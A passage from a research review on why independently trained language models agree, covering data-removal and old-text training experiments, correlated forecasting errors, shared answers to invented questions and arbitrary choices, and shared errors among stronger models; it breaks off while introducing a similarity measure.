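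Removing documents always lowered accuracy, but never to the level of guessing. The models may have learned the answers from earlier documents or by combining several documents that each contain part of the answer. The search also selected many unhelpful documents. In samples of the documents chosen by Nadkarni and colleagues' different search methods, GPT-5 classified between 10% and 61% as containing enough information to answer the question.

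These results don't favour either explanation, because a model that learns about the world from text needs documents about a fact as much as a model that only repeats the text does. The accuracy that remained after removal could come from overlooked documents, or from the model working out the fact from related ones. Nadkarni and colleagues changed only short, early stretches of training, so the effects might not last until the end of training.

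A third experiment changed the text without removing documents, so it came closer to separating the two explanations. In the WinoBias test, a model reads a sentence about two people with different professions and must work out which of them "he" or "she" refers to. Models do better when the pronoun fits the stereotype of the profession. When Nadkarni and colleagues swapped the gender of pronouns in documents that mention such professions, changing less than 1% of the tokens, that gap shrank. The actual numbers of men and women in each profession had not changed, so the models were following the text.

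The experiments also show how much identical training runs can differ. The original models had correctly answered all the questions chosen for removal, but when Nadkarni and colleagues repeated the training with the same text in the same order, the new models got only 78% to 90% right. The researchers attribute the variation between runs to splitting the work across many processors. Even models with the same starting weights and the same documents will therefore disagree on some questions, especially on facts they have only just learned.

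### Models that have read only old text

Old books are a natural counterfactual corpus. Chemistry and astronomy work the same way now as they did in 1900, but much of what people write about them has changed. A model trained only on old text is following that text if it gives the answers of the period. If it instead gives today's answer to a question that writers then got wrong, it must have inferred something they missed.

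Several groups have trained such models. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents models trained on Polish text from before 1918 and mentions others, including Ranke-4B, a family with training cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out that researchers can't just ask a modern model to answer as if it were 1900, because that doesn't reliably remove later knowledge.

The most direct test using an overturned belief is in *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026), which trained a model with 110 million weights on text that places the Earth at the centre of the universe. The model occasionally wrote that the Earth moves, but it never described a consistent system with the Sun at the centre. Further training on Earth-centred astronomy made statements that the Earth moves rarer, and the paper concludes that they were mostly chance combinations of words.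 The model was too small to show whether a more capable one could have worked out that the Earth orbits the Sun.

Models trained on old texts also answer questions about things the writers of those texts had never heard of. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a model of Classical Chinese that gave a fluent but entirely wrong explanation of the internet in terms of manufacturing quotas under the Qing dynasty.

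Some models trained on recent text also repeat outdated science, even when a correction exists. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example of OLMo 3 confidently repeating an invalidated claim. One example can't show how common this is. One possible reason for it is that an influential claim can appear in many more documents than its correction.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) reports the best comparison so far of training on old and modern text. It compares talkie, the model trained on English text from before 1931, with a "modern twin" that has the same architecture and was trained on web text with the same amount of computation. The two models did about equally well on language understanding and working with numbers. The twin did better on tests of knowledge, but removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly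 halved the gap.

Differences in text quality probably explain part of the remaining gap. Software transcribed the old pages from scans, and its errors make training much less efficient. In one test, a model trained on the raw scanned text achieved 30% of the performance of a model trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computation. Cleaning the text with simple rules raised this to 70%.

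Levine and colleagues ask how much of what we know about language models is about the web, since nearly all modern models learn from it directly or through other models. Their twin models, trained by the same method on very different text, could help answer this. But they report how often each model is right, and we would also need to know how often both give the same wrong answer.

They also tested whether talkie could solve problems its training text didn't cover. After reading a few examples of Python, a programming language invented decades after its training cutoff, it wrote some correct one-line programs. In one case, it reversed a cipher that shifts each letter by five places by changing a plus sign to a minus. This shows that a model can find some right answers that no document in its corpus contains. The AI researcher Demis Hassabis has suggested the much harder test of whether a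 model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

### Style, dates and leaks

Models trained on old text are hard to interpret because old text also differs in style. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights, on English text from 1700 to 1913. They tested it on multiple-choice questions about what happens next in everyday situations such as cooking, then had Claude rewrite some of the questions in an older style. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, while the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66% to 54%. The situations were similar, so the models probably did better when the wording resembled their training text.

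*Chronologic* (2026) found a similar effect on questions about the past. When researchers scored models by the probability they assigned to each answer, some modern models did worse than random guessing because they assigned higher probabilities to wrong answers in modern language than to authentic ones. A low or high score on an old-text test therefore may not reflect a model's knowledge.

A model's answers can also reflect different years before its training cutoff. Asked for the current president of the United States, talkie may name Herbert Hoover, who was in office in 1930, but Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* also quotes an answer that names James Buchanan and says Lincoln will succeed him. On a scientific question, talkie could give a view from 1860 or from 1930. Two models trained on old text might then disagree because they draw on different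 decades.

Later text can also leak into the corpus. Talkie's answers include some details about the Second World War and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced one of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to a series of publications that began before 1913. Their filter had used the year the series started. On questions about events after the models' cutoffs, answers from talkie and TypewriterLM showed some knowledge at most 0.9% of the time. But on the strictest test, TypewriterLM correctly recalled only 6% of events from before its cutoff, so its corpus may cover more later events than the model can recall.

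Tuning can also introduce modern habits. Levine and colleagues used Claude to judge talkie's answers and to hold practice conversations with it, and an earlier version wrote in lists after this training. If talkie's chat version agrees with Claude, this may be partly because Claude helped to train it. Comparing the untuned versions avoids this problem.

### What a direct test of agreement would need

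Most of these experiments measure how often a single model is right, which doesn't determine how often two models give the same answer. Krestnikov's smallest models preferred the false solution in 72% of cases when it made up 60% of the text. If two such models prefer the false solution on the same problems, they agree every time. If their preferences are unrelated, they agree about 60% of the time (0.72² + 0.28²).

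A direct test could start with two corpora that have no documents in common. Researchers would add the same falsehood to a copy of each, in differently worded documents, and train one model on each of the four corpora. If both models trained on the altered copies gave the false answer and the other two gave the true one, this would show that shared descriptions are enough to make models agree on an error. If all four gave the true answer, even though the false one was more common in the altered copies, this would support the view that models agree because of the world.

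Researchers could also add the same number of false documents with a different wrong answer in each, to test how much the effect depends on the errors being consistent. Every model would need a different seed, since models with a shared early history agree more. Several runs on each corpus would show how much models disagree even when trained on the same data.

The choice of falsehoods matters too. A wrong appeal deadline conflicts with very little else in a corpus, but a claim that Bogotá is on the coast conflicts with maps, travel times and descriptions of its climate. If most documents that mention the city's location put it on the coast, a model that had learned how these facts fit together might still place it in the mountains, while a model that only followed the most common statement would place it by the sea. Researchers could vary how many conflicting facts remain in the text and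 record whether separately trained models agree on the true answer.

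## Agreement about events after the training cutoff

Suppose someone asks five language models in March whether Colombia's Constitutional Court will strike down a new tax law by July. All five have training cutoffs in the previous year, so if they all put the chance at about 70%, they can't be repeating a memorised answer.

Language models that all give a 70% chance that a court will strike down a law may still have got that number from shared text, even if the court rules after their training cutoffs. They could have been trained on the same articles by scholars who expected the law to fall. They could instead have learned from different sources that the court had struck down similar laws. Tuning may also have given them similar tendencies, such as avoiding extreme probabilities. If they can search the web, they may all find the same news report.

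Perfect forecasters would also agree. Suppose two people know that a bag holds seven red balls and three white ones, and each forecasts the next draw. Both should give red a 70% chance. If the ball is white, both forecasts miss by the same amount, although neither person made a mistake or copied the other. Two models' forecasts may likewise miss together simply because something unlikely happened, whereas two models that give the same wrong answer to an exam question have both made a mistake.

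### The Brier score

Forecasting studies often measure accuracy with the Brier score. For each question, it takes the difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. It then squares the differences and averages them over all N questions:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

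The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters do best by stating the probability they believe. As Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, explain, such rules discourage unjustified confidence. If the true chance is 70%, a forecaster who says q can expect a score of

$$0.7(1-q)^2+0.3q^2=0.21+(q-0.7)^2$$

which is lowest when q is 0.7. The remaining 0.21 is due to chance, and no forecaster can avoid it.

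A football match can end in three ways, so researchers add up the squared differences for a home win, a draw and an away win. This version of the score runs from 0 to 2, and a forecast that gives each result a one-third chance scores 0.667.

### Outcomes the models may have known

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports error correlations averaging 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. But the questions resolved between January 2019 and December 2025, and the models made their forecasts in 2025, so many outcomes predate the models' training cutoffs.

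The paper tried to filter out leaked outcomes. It dropped a question if all three models were right and all three gave a probability above 95% or below 5%. This removed 154 questions, and the mean correlation on the other 414 was 0.78.

The filter keeps a question if only two of the three models have memorized the outcome, or if all three have memorized it but assign it a probability of only 90%. It also removes questions that were easy to forecast without memorization. Because it removes only correct forecasts, it makes the models look less skilled. GPT-4o's Brier score worsened from 0.183 to 0.242 after filtering, which is hardly better than answering 50% every time.

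Selecting questions by date avoids these problems. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) tested 15 models on 254 questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. The models' cutoffs ranged from March 2023 to August 2025. Large commercial models appeared to outperform small ones by 35.8%, but the gap shrank to 8.9% on the 94 questions that resolved after 1 September 2025. Much of the apparent gap may therefore have come from the large models' later cutoffs.

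Selecting questions by date only works if the training cutoffs are right, and published cutoffs differ. Douven lists August 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and September 2024 for Qwen2.5-7B. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) gives January 2026 for Sonnet and October 2023 for Qwen. If the later date for Sonnet is correct, some of the 94 questions may have resolved before its cutoff.

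Web search can also leak outcomes. Xu and colleagues distinguish leakage through training data from leakage through material supplied with the question. A model with an early cutoff could still find an article published after the event, unless researchers block such articles or ask the question before the event happens.

### The same outcome in both errors

Even without leaks, the correlations between the models' forecast errors would be hard to interpret, because each error is the forecast minus an outcome that all the models share. This shared outcome can have a large effect on the correlations.

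Suppose two forecasters have no skill and have never met. Their forecasts are unrelated to the outcomes and to each other. The variance of the outcomes is v, and the variance of each person's forecasts is s². The two errors have only the outcome in common, so their covariance is v, while each error has a variance of v + s². Their correlation is

$$r=\frac{v}{v+s^2}$$

If 40% of the events happen, the variance of the outcomes, v, is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If the forecasts have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, their variance, s², is 0.04. Two people guessing independently would then have an error correlation of 0.24/0.28 = 0.86, which is higher than the correlation found for GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini.

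Skill reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. Suppose each model's forecasts are on average d higher for events that happened than for events that didn't. Among events with the same outcome, its forecasts have a variance of u², and the two models' forecasts have a correlation of w. The error correlation becomes

$$r=\frac{(1-d)^2v+w\,u^2}{(1-d)^2v+u^2}$$

We want to know w, which measures how similar the forecasts are among events with the same outcome. To estimate it, we need d, the gap between the average forecast for events that happened and the average for events that didn't. The published Brier scores and average errors imply an error variance of about 0.16. If 40% of the events happened, an error correlation of 0.77 implies a w of about 0.1 when d is 30 percentage points and about 0.6 when d is 50. The paper doesn't report d, so its 0.77 could come from forecasts that are nearly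 unrelated or quite similar by this measure.

Researchers can calculate w directly by correlating two models' forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't. They can also shuffle one model's forecasts among questions with the same outcome and measure how much the error correlation falls.

Even w doesn't isolate shared mistakes. Some events that didn't happen were much more likely than others, and two good forecasters would both give the more likely ones higher probabilities. Researchers could allow for this by subtracting a strong public forecast, such as bookmakers' odds, from each model's forecast and correlating the differences. If two models both rate a team higher than the bookmakers do, the information in the odds doesn't explain that agreement.

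Li and colleagues used squared errors, which have a similar problem. They gave four Claude models and two Qwen models, all without web search, 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The average correlation between two models' squared errors was 0.42 for events up to the end of 2024 and 0.62 for events from 30 June 2025 onwards. Among the Claude models, it rose from 0.53 to 0.75.

But two models that answer 30% to every question have perfectly correlated squared errors, 0.49 when the event happens and 0.09 when it doesn't. Models that know little about an event may stay close to a base rate like this, and Li and colleagues suggest that such hedging explains the rise. Claude Opus became worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones in the later period, which fits their explanation.

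The later period isn't free of leaks either, because it began before the cutoffs that Li and colleagues list for three of the four Claude models. On questions from this period, the Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, compared with 0.216 for always forecasting the overall frequency of "yes". Their forecasts therefore contained some information about individual events, but not much.

### Biases that people share

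*The Oracle's Fingerprint* also offers some evidence for shared descriptions. All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The size of this bias varied by topic much as it did for Metaculus's human forecasters before ChatGPT's release, with a correlation of 0.87 across five topics. On technology questions, both groups overestimated the likelihood of events by about 25 points. The paper suggests that the models learned from the same media and public debate that had shaped the human forecasters' expectations.

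This evidence is weak. The earlier period had only 16 technology questions, and the correlation was −0.28 for questions that resolved after ChatGPT's release. People and models were also forecasting the same outcomes, so both would look too optimistic if unusually few of the predicted technologies arrived on time, even if they had reached their forecasts separately.

### Forecasts recorded before the match

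Recording forecasts before the events happen rules out leaked outcomes. *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) did this for all 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup. Seven models from different developers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, gave probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win after 90 minutes. Each model made forecasts at three times before each match, with and without web search and with two prompts, for a total of 8,736 forecasts.

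About a day before kick-off, the average correlation between two models' probabilities was 0.943, and no pair was below 0.903. These are correlations between forecasts, so the shared outcome can't inflate them, but they partly reflect obvious differences between teams. Most people who follow football would give Spain a better chance against Cape Verde than against Uruguay.

Averaging the seven models' forecasts improved the Brier score by only 0.0047 over the average model. This gain is another measure of agreement, as an identity in Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, shows. For B forecasts with an average of p̄,

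$$(\bar p-o)^2=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}(p_b-o)^2-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}(p_b-\bar p)^2$$

The last term is the gain from averaging, and it depends only on how far apart the forecasts are. Suppose two models forecast an event at 60% and 80%, and it happens. Their scores are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10, while their average forecast of 70% scores 0.09. The gain of 0.01 is the square of each model's 10-point distance from the average forecast, and it would be the same if the event hadn't happened. In the football study, the gain of 0.0047 is a total across the three possible results of a match, so a typical probability was only about 4 percentage points from the average of the seven models.

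The forecasts were also fairly accurate. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a Brier score of 0.497, compared with 0.498 for bookmakers' final odds and 0.507 for the average of the seven models. The models therefore agreed on something real about the teams, but they could have learned it from sports writing by good judges of football.

### Shared odds and news

The models might have agreed because they read the same odds or news. The prompts gave only basic facts such as the teams, the stage and the date, but with web search, the models' explanations mentioned betting markets or odds 60 percentage points more often and recent form 68 points more often.

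The models' forecasts were about as similar without search as with it. Schröder and colleagues measured this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical forecasts and can't exceed 0.69. It averaged 0.0045 without search and 0.0043 with it, a difference that chance could explain. Search did improve the average Brier score, from 0.535 to 0.512. So the models didn't need current news or odds to agree, only what they had learned in training, though that may have included older odds and the same team rankings.

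When models receive the same research, differences in their forecasts can't come from different news. In a retrospective test, Aitchison and colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic gave five models 113 Metaculus tournament questions that resolved between May and July 2025. The models' training cutoffs all came before the tournament started. The research was gathered beforehand and written into fixed prompts, so the models apparently had the same evidence.

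Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 made similar forecasts. Grok 4 differed more, as did a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that the researchers had tuned for forecasting. The researchers then tried 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among the models. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect forecasting scores 100, the best combination without Grok 4 scored about 1.7 points lower than the best overall. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the best score by less than 0.1 points. Grok 4 was only third in accuracy on its own, so it helped mainly because its forecasts differed from those of the other models.

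Shared evidence alone therefore doesn't make all models agree. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that Grok 4's main training may have been unusual, but they didn't test this. Later training may also make a model's forecasts more distinctive, as it seems to have done for the tuned model. It is uncertain how much Grok 4 contributed, because the researchers chose the best team on the same 113 questions they used to score it and gave no confidence intervals.

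### Tournaments between bots

Metaculus ran a live tournament from January to April 2026, in which 173 bots forecast 297 events. The 65 bots that it ranked to compare language models all used the same prompt, which included a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. The twelve highest-ranked of these bots also used the same news service, AskNews. If they agreed, the cause could be the prompt or the news as easily as what the models learned in training.

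The choice of news source may not matter much for accuracy. According to Metaculus, eleven bots that used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search setups had similar scores. But bots with similar scores can still be wrong about different events.

Metaculus also compared teams of bots with a team of ten professional forecasters on 99 questions. The best bot scored 4.5 points below the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored about 2 points below. Teams of more than ten did worse. Correlated errors would limit the gain from adding bots, but the larger teams also included weaker bots, and the team scores can't separate the two effects. Jan Flatley-Feldman, whose bot was the highest-placed open-source entry, combined several models and included Grok because its forecasts correlated weakly with the others'.

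Some models may now be accurate enough that they have to agree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that several models are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. If two models are always within 5 percentage points of the true probability, they can't be more than 10 points apart, no matter how each became accurate.

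### When every forecast agrees

The value of a unanimous answer depends on the chance that the models copied one source. Researchers could test unanimous forecasts by collecting events to which every model gave at least a 90% chance and counting how many happened. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports 154 questions on which all three models made extreme forecasts and were right, but it doesn't report how often all three made extreme forecasts and were wrong.

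The football study is a small test. Before the tournament, the seven models each picked the winner of all 12 groups four times, using each of the two prompts with and without search. All 28 picks were the same in 11 groups, and ten of those shared picks were right. The wrong one was Portugal in Group K, which Colombia won.

Schröder and colleagues call this a shared error. But if Portugal had a 60% chance of winning the group, every good forecaster would have picked Portugal, with a 40% chance that all of them would be wrong. Asking for a single winner makes forecasters unanimous even when they only moderately favor one team. Eleven groups are also too few to tell whether unanimous picks are right 75% or 95% of the time.

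Agreement can also be a sign that something is easy to forecast. Ramdowar (2026), in *When AI Advisors Agree*, studied seven AI investment advisers, all based on Gemini models, that had forecast the returns of 232 assets. Their combined forecasts missed by an average of 10.3 percentage points in the quarter of cases where the advisers disagreed least, and by 21.1 points where they disagreed most. Predicting no change in price missed by similar amounts, 9.9 and 21.2 points. The advisers agreed most about less volatile assets, whose returns are easier for anyone to forecast.

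Ramdowar also checked whether the advisers predicted the right direction. When at least six of the seven agreed on whether an asset would rise or fall, their average forecast had the right direction 53% of the time, only slightly better than chance, compared with 44% when fewer agreed. All seven advisers used models from one developer, so a panel of models from several developers might do better.

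## Agreement on questions that have no true answer

Suppose the lawyer in Bogotá invents a court ruling and asks her five models which of four outcomes it had. If all five pick the second, they can't have learned it from the ruling or from reports about it. Something else made them agree, such as clues in her wording, similar training text or similar tuning. Like a placebo in a drug trial, a question with no true answer shows how much models agree when the truth can't be the cause.

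Researchers can't simply subtract the agreement rate on invented questions from the rate on real ones, because habits affect a model's answer less when it has learned the correct one. Suppose two models have learned the answers to the same 80% of exam questions, and habits make them agree on half of the rest. They agree on 90% of the exam (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5), and habits account for only 10 of those 90 percentage points, even if the same models agree on half of all invented questions.

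### Questions about invented concepts

In *Shared Imagination*, Yilun Zhou and colleagues at Salesforce tested 13 models from four families: GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama 3. Each model wrote 680 questions on 17 college subjects. For half of them, the direct questions, the model made up a concept and wrote a question about it with four options, marking one as correct. For the other half, the context questions, it first wrote a textbook paragraph about a made-up concept and then a question that the paragraph answers. The models answering the questions never saw the paragraph, and they received the options in random order.

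GPT-4o wrote a direct question about which celestial event announces the return of the Enlightened Sage Paulasha in the Zorban faith. The options include an eclipse of the twin moons and the rising of the Blue Comet.

Models picked the intended option for 54% of direct questions and 86% of context questions. The table breaks these figures down by averaging the results that Zhou and colleagues published for each pair of models:

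| Who answers | Direct questions | Context questions |
|---|---|---|
| The model that wrote the question | 57% | 87% |
| Another model from the same family | 55% | 88% |
| A model from another family | 53% | 86% |
| Human researchers | 35% | 55% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% |

Models from rival developers did almost as well as the model that wrote the question. Most of their agreement must therefore come from something all four model families share, and little of it from any one developer's private data or tuning.

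These rates measure how often a model's answer matches the writer's choice, but they also limit how often two models can disagree. If two models each match the writer on 86% of a shared set of questions, they must agree with each other on at least 72% of them. The rates exclude refusals, however. Claude 3 Opus had the highest success rate on direct questions, 60%, but answered only 44% of them, and it may have declined the ones it found hardest.

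### Clues that any reader could use

Some invented questions contain clues to their intended answers. In a physics question generated by Llama 3 8B, a made-up quantity is directly proportional to the square of a particle's angular momentum. The question is how this quantity relates to energy density, and the intended answer is also "directly proportional".

The human scores help measure such clues. Three of the researchers answered a sample of 340 questions without knowing which were direct and which were context questions. They beat guessing by 10 points on direct questions and 30 points on context questions, compared with 29 and 61 for the models. So clues that people notice could explain about a third of the models' success on direct questions and half on context questions. Experts might notice more, since three AI researchers are unlikely to know all 17 subjects well. Zhou and colleagues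 also suggest having people write the questions. If models matched human writers as often as they match each other, the clues would probably be ones that people share.

Simple rules don't fully explain the models' success either. The intended option was the longest in over half of most models' context questions, but always choosing the longest would not produce a rate of 86%. Zhou and colleagues also tried choosing the option whose text was the most predictable reply to the question according to a model. Across four open models, this method succeeded on 32% to 34% of direct questions and 49% to 56% of context questions, close to the human scores. The models may do better by comparing the options with one another.

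Showing the options in the writer's original order generally raised success, by as much as 10 points when models answered their own direct questions. The main experiment shuffled the options, so a shared preference for certain positions can't explain its results.

In another test, four GPT models answered without seeing any options, and GPT-4o rated how closely their answers matched the original ones. The answers still tended to resemble the options, especially for context questions. Clues in the options therefore can't fully explain the agreement, but the questions may also contain clues, and GPT-4o belongs to the same family as the models it judged.

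Knowledge of real physics might still help with invented physics, so Zhou and colleagues' questions about made-up stories are a useful check. One question is what message was hidden in a locket that Sarah found in the basement, and the intended answer is a secret code. Scientific knowledge can't reveal the message, though familiarity with adventure stories might help someone guess it. Models picked the intended option 54% of the time for direct questions, the same rate as for invented concepts. Writing the story first raised success only to 58%, so the very high rate for context questions doesn't extend to every kind of invention.

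### Similar text or similar training

A Google search found nothing relevant for over 90% of the invented concepts, so the models were probably not repeating documents about them. The models could still have learned how textbooks define a new term, or how exam writers phrase a correct option.

Zhou and colleagues also tested older models and models that had not been tuned after pretraining. The older ones, including GPT-NeoX 20B, mostly did little better than guessing. The untuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did about as well as the tuned ones, so a model doesn't need tuning to find the intended answer. But tuned models wrote all the questions, and their tuning may have created clues in them that untuned models can also use.

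In the 2025 journal version of their paper, Zhou and colleagues give two differing explanations for the agreement. In one passage, they argue that the cause is probably a part of the training recipe other than the data, because the concepts are so unlikely to appear in any corpus. In the discussion, they name increasingly similar training corpora as the biggest factor, noting that GPT-NeoX learned from about 240 billion tokens, whereas newer models learn from around 10 trillion, with heavy overlap between developers. Both explanations could be partly right if models trained in similar ways extrapolate similarly from similar text.

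GPT-NeoX's result is weak evidence for either view. It may have failed because it can't handle multiple-choice questions, as the small Pythia models did on half of their tests. Researchers could check this by giving it real questions in the same format.

### Which sentences matter

*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (July 2026) studied a more ordinary task with no answer key, choosing the most important sentences in a document. Eighteen models from 11 companies ranked every sentence in 120 web documents by importance, and the study kept the top fifth of each ranking. It compared these selections with 2,523 sets of highlights that readers had made in the same documents for their own purposes.

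Readers and models can pick the same sentences just because both favour certain positions or lengths. The study therefore measures

$$\text{excess agreement}=\frac{|A\cap B|-\mathbb{E}\,|A'\cap B'|}{b}$$

where A and B are two selections of b sentences each. A′ and B′ replace them with random sentences of similar position and length, and 𝔼 is the average over many such replacements. In a typical document of 70 sentences, each selection has 14. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 shared 8.7 of these, against 5.9 expected, so their excess agreement was 2.8 sentences, or 0.20. Two readers shared 4.1 against 3.5 expected, an excess of 0.6 sentences, or 0.04.

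GPT-5.4 and Claude are an unusually close pair. Median agreement across all 153 pairs of models was 0.093, a little over twice the agreement between readers, and 28 pairs agreed less than two readers do. Agreement between a model and a reader ranged from 0.006 to 0.047, and no model agreed with readers detectably more than readers agree with each other.

Several controls narrow down the cause of the agreement. Rewording the prompt left GPT-5.4 with 91% of its usual agreement with itself, so the exact wording matters little. Pairs of models from different companies had a median agreement of 0.089, and Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.259, so company style isn't the main cause. Fixed procedures don't automatically agree, since ten pairs of older algorithms for selecting sentences had a median of −0.002.

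The human comparison is less fair than these controls, because models were told to look for importance while readers highlighted whatever they liked. When a model had to predict what a reader would highlight, its choices agreed with its original ones only 39% as much as usual. Having the same goal may therefore explain much of the agreement between models, although the new task may also have made the model's choices worse.

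The study also kept each model's highest-ranked sentences but discarded readers' surplus highlights at random. When it discarded the models' surplus sentences at random too, the agreement between GPT-5.4 and Claude fell from 0.203 to 0.122, still three times the agreement among readers.

It is also debatable whether this task has no true answer. Many articles have a main claim, and two models that both pick the sentence stating it have found out something about the article. The study argues against this because no model clearly agrees with readers more than other humans do. But a reader who highlights a quotation for a speech isn't trying to identify the main claim, so agreement with readers is a poor test of whether a model has found it.

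Agreement was higher among larger and newer models. Median agreement was 0.041 between two small models and 0.164 between two frontier models. It was 0.056 between two models from 2024 and 0.178 between two from 2026. The panel had no frontier models from 2024, so the study couldn't separate the effects of size and recency. Agreement with readers rose too, from 0.013 to 0.037. The study later tested four OpenAI models released within a few months of each other and found no steady rise from one release to the next.

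### Picking a word or a number

Models have fewer clues to go on when a choice is arbitrary. When Parikh asked the 105 models to "pick a word", without giving a category, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". That word ranked 113th by general frequency among the 122 different words the models gave.

People also have favourites, so Parikh compared the models' answers with the first answers of American students in an earlier study. When asked for a tree, 31% of the students named oak first, as did 95% of the models' answers. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of 20 categories, and the most common answer made up an average of 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. One exception was countries, where two-thirds of the students named the United States, while the models, which have no home country, named it in two of 820 answers.

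Shared human culture could explain why people and models both favour oak, but not why models choose it much more often. Part of the difference comes from tuning. Parikh compared the probabilities that open models, before tuning, gave to the panel's most popular answers, about six per category. The models already gave the overall favourite the highest probability in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance. In OLMo 3.1 32B, that figure was still 68% after tuning on example responses, but the share of the model's answers that named the favourite rose from 23% to 54%. Some of that increase reflects learning to answer the question at all.

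By contrast, OLMo 3.1 32B never answered "serendipity" in 199 attempts before tuning, but did so 14% of the time after training on example responses. So most of the preferences Parikh measured seem to exist before tuning, but tuning can also introduce a new one.

A model asked for a random number has even less basis for choosing an answer. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the exact probability that open models give to each number in a range. With numbers from 1 to 30, a model without preferences would give each about 3%. Ansari compared 15 models before and after tuning, and tuning moved all of them further from this even spread.

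The untuned Gemma 3 4B gives no number more than 6% of the time, so it can't match another model's random choice more often than that. After tuning, it almost always gives 17. Qwen3-4B does so 98% of the time, so the two now nearly always agree. But the tuned Gemma 3 1B almost always gives 15, so it hardly ever agrees with the 4B version. If every model gives its most probable number, 17% of the 105 possible pairs match before tuning and 26% after.

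Tuning therefore makes each model more predictable without necessarily making models agree, though it does give them some common habits. Tuned models avoid round numbers, which untuned models don't, and they almost never choose the first or last number in the range. For numbers from 1 to 10, tuned models favoured 7 in 28 of 33 tests. People also favour 7, which 28% of 1,770 people chose in earlier studies when asked for a number from 0 to 9. Models could have picked up this preference from human writing or from tuning examples.

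### Separating text, method and tuning

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of how similar models' open-ended answers are, proposes testing models without instruction tuning as a next step to separate the effects of main training from those of later tuning. But untuned models from different developers still have similar architectures and overlapping training text. If two of them prefer "oak", tuning can't be the cause, but the preference could still come from either the overlapping text or the similar architectures.

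Researchers could instead ask arbitrary questions of untuned models trained by one method on different corpora, such as those in DataDecide. If these models agreed less than models that differ only in their seeds, the training text would explain the difference. Researchers could make this comparison even if the untuned models follow instructions poorly, by measuring probabilities directly as Parikh and Ansari did.

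The researchers could then tune copies of each model on two different sets of example responses. Suppose two models name the same tree 30% of the time when both their corpora and their tuning examples differ, 50% when they share only the corpus, and 70% when they share only the tuning examples. Sharing a corpus would add 20 points and sharing tuning examples would add 40. The remaining 30% could come from the common method, from descriptions found in both corpora or both tuning sets, or from chance. Repeating the experiment with a different architecture would show how much of that 30% depends on the architecture.

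## Whether growing agreement among stronger models shows convergence on reality

Suppose the lawyer in Bogotá notices that last year's models disagreed about her question, while this year's stronger models all pick option C. She might reason that because there is only one reality, models that get closer to it must also get closer to each other. She might then conclude from their growing agreement that they are converging on reality.

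Her conclusion doesn't follow, because models that match the same textbook more closely also match each other more closely. Stronger models also give more right answers, so they would agree more often even if their errors were unrelated. Researchers have therefore looked at shared errors and internal representations.

Rising error agreement can't be direct evidence of convergence on reality, since a model that matched reality would make no errors. It also doesn't show that models are getting worse. Suppose two weak models miss the same 25% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 35% of those, while two strong models miss the same 5% and give the same wrong answer on 70% of those. Error agreement is twice as high for the strong models, but they give the same wrong answer on only 3.5% of all questions, compared with about 9% for the weak models.

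### Stronger models share more of their errors

Kim and colleagues examined 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, with more than 12,000 questions on each. When two models both answered a Hugging Face question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average. Random errors would match 12.7% of the time, because most of the questions have ten options. On HELM, which has four options per question, the average was 60%, compared with one third for random errors.

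They then used a regression to find which pairs of models share the most errors. On Hugging Face, having the same developer added 0.066 to error agreement, and having the same base architecture added 0.076. More accurate models shared more errors even after controlling for these factors. For two HELM models from different companies, the regression predicts an error agreement of 0.52 if both are one standard deviation below average accuracy and 0.74 if both are one standard deviation above it.

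The effect was much smaller on Hugging Face, where the same comparison gives a rise from about 0.39 to 0.45. The HELM regression also couldn't control for architecture, because many developers don't disclose it.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend with a measure they call CAPA. It has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but its chance level is how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree:

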